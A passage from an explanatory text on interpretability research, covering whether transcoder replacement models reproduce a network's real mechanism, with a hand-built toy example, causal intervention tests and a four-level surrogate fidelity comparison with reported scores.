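### The right outputs from the wrong mechanism

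A replacement model might match the original's outputs by a different method. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, lists "the proxy fidelity problem" among the field's open problems. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even a transcoder with no error on its training data could have learned a different function, and would then make large errors on unfamiliar inputs. They hope that varied training data and the need to match every dense layer make this less likely.

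A post on the forum LessWrong, *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful*, gives an example small enough to check completely. Its authors built a network by hand that takes four inputs, a, b, c and d, each +1 or −1. The network outputs 1 if a differs from b and c differs from d, and 0 otherwise. It has two dense layers:

1. The first has four units. One computes ReLU(a − b − 1), which is 1 if a is +1 and b is −1, and 0 otherwise. Another does the same with a and b swapped, so exactly one of the two outputs 1 if a and b differ. The other two units compare c and d in the same way.
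2. The second adds up these four outputs, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, so it outputs 1 only if both pairs differ.

A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly, but it used no features in the second layer. Eight features in the first layer worked as a lookup table and produced the final answer directly. Anyone reading the transcoder would conclude that the answer comes straight from the inputs, but the original network computes it from two intermediate results and can't produce it without the second-layer unit.

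The penalty on active features encourages this shortcut. It depends on the combined length of all of a feature's output weights, so letting an active feature write to another layer adds little to the penalty. If the weights for each of two layers have length 1, the combined length is √2, or about 1.4. Using a separate feature for each layer would bring the total to about 2. Ordinary per-layer transcoders cannot take this shortcut because each feature writes to only one layer.

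There are signs of this in real language models too. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In the cross-layer graphs for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, features in the first two layers made nearly all of the contribution to the answer. These results are only indirect evidence, because no one knows the correct graph for either model. Ameisen and colleagues also give an example in which a per-layer transcoder shows features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer version hides this process, so it would be unfaithful if the original model really works that way.

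Commenters on the LessWrong post disagreed about how much this matters. One cared about a false mechanism only if it led to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing the toy transcoder on numbers other than +1 and −1. An author replied that two mechanisms could give the same output for every input and still differ, as repeated addition and the multiplication method taught in school do.

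Both positions are reasonable because they serve different purposes. Someone who only wants to predict the original model's outputs needs a stand-in that computes the same function on the relevant inputs. But the stand-in must contain the same steps as the original if someone wants to know whether the original really works through a calculation, or wants to change one of its steps.

### Causal tests on the original

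The most direct way to address this worry is to change something inside the original model and check whether the result matches the stand-in's prediction. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for 36 + 59, the graph contained one set of features for the last digits and another for the approximate size of the sum. They suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. Only the last digit changed, which supports the idea of two separate paths, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. But suppressing the features for the 9 in 59 gave 91, not the 92 expected from 6 + 6, so the details of the explanation are probably incomplete.

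In a broader comparison across 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in turn and measured the effect on later features in the original model. The rank correlation between these effects and the graph's predictions was 0.72, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical.

A harder test was to make the same change in the local replacement and the original, then compare the effects on the whole internal state. One layer later, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles). The differences then grew significantly from layer to layer. Without such a change, the local replacement matches the original exactly, so comparing their outputs would not have revealed these differences.

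The causal tests are fairly coarse. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several features at once and reported the layer range with the largest effect. They often had to push features well below zero to change the model's answer. They also kept the attention weights fixed, so the tests missed any effect that works by changing attention. The method almost guarantees that a direct effect of one feature on another will appear, so only the indirect effects really test the graph. The evidence supports a rough account of particular answers, but not the replacement model as a whole.

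Another check is to build hybrids, with some layers from the original and some from the stand-in. If a later layer of the stand-in only works because it compensates for an earlier layer's errors, it should do badly when the original supplies its input. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* reports such tests. Hybrids came steadily closer to the original as they used more of its layers, which suggests that each stand-in layer imitated the layer it replaced. When one term was removed from the training loss, the internal states still looked similar to the original's, but the hybrids' predictions diverged much more.

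### Four levels of fidelity

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, propose a series of checks that can be applied according to how much access a researcher has. Their surrogates were other language models, not simplified copies. They wanted to know whether a study of an open model, whose weights anyone can download, is evidence about a closed one such as GPT-4o. They compared 11 models from four families on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages:

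- **Prediction fidelity** compares the models' log-odds, log P(yes) − log P(no), for each question.
- **Attribution fidelity** compares how much the log-odds change when researchers delete a sentence or a word from the prompt.
- **Mechanistic fidelity** compares what happens inside the models, such as where they attend and how a deletion changes their final internal state.
- **Cross-level fidelity** measures how well the surrogate's internal workings predict changes in the other model's log-odds.

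Each score is a squared correlation, which runs from 0 to 1. It ignores scale, so two models would score 1 even if one always gave log-odds twice as large as the other's. The reported figures are medians over pairs of models. The mechanistic comparisons were possible only for the open models.

| Level | Comparison | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | log-odds | 0.72 |
| Attribution | effect of deleting a sentence | 0.45 |
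| Attribution | effect of deleting a word | 0.17 |
| Mechanistic | average attention | 0.90 |
| Mechanistic | size of the internal change | 0.84 |
| Mechanistic | direction of the internal change | 0.20 |
| Cross-level | surrogate's average attention and the other model's attributions | 0.002 |

The models usually agreed more about the answer than about which sentences supported it. They attended to much the same text, but this overlap was almost useless for predicting which deletions would change another model's answer. The low score for direction helps explain why, because a deletion changes the log-odds only to the extent that it moves the internal state in the direction that separates "yes" from "no". Two models can therefore react equally strongly to a deletion and still change their answers differently.

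The score for prediction is high partly because both models answer correctly. When Chlenski and colleagues looked only at questions whose answer was "true", the median for prediction fell to 0.50, close to the 0.43 for attribution. For "false" questions, the medians were 0.41 for prediction and 0.43 for attribution. When they kept only questions that both models got right, attribution scored higher than prediction. Control students address the same problem in distillation.

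A surrogate that does poorly on average can still work well in some cases. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B, an open model, to identify the sentence that most influenced GPT-4o's answer. On the third of prompts where a single sentence gave the strongest support, Qwen found the right one 82% of the time. Choosing at random would be right 29% of the time, and choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question would be right 63% of the time. On the other two-thirds of prompts, Qwen was right 47% of the time.

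Researchers could apply the same four levels more thoroughly to a replacement model, because they have the original's weights. The results would still depend on the inputs tested. A head reduced to four dimensions would pass a prediction test on short, familiar bracket strings, so researchers need to repeat the checks on the unfamiliar inputs that concern them, such as deeper nesting or disguised requests.
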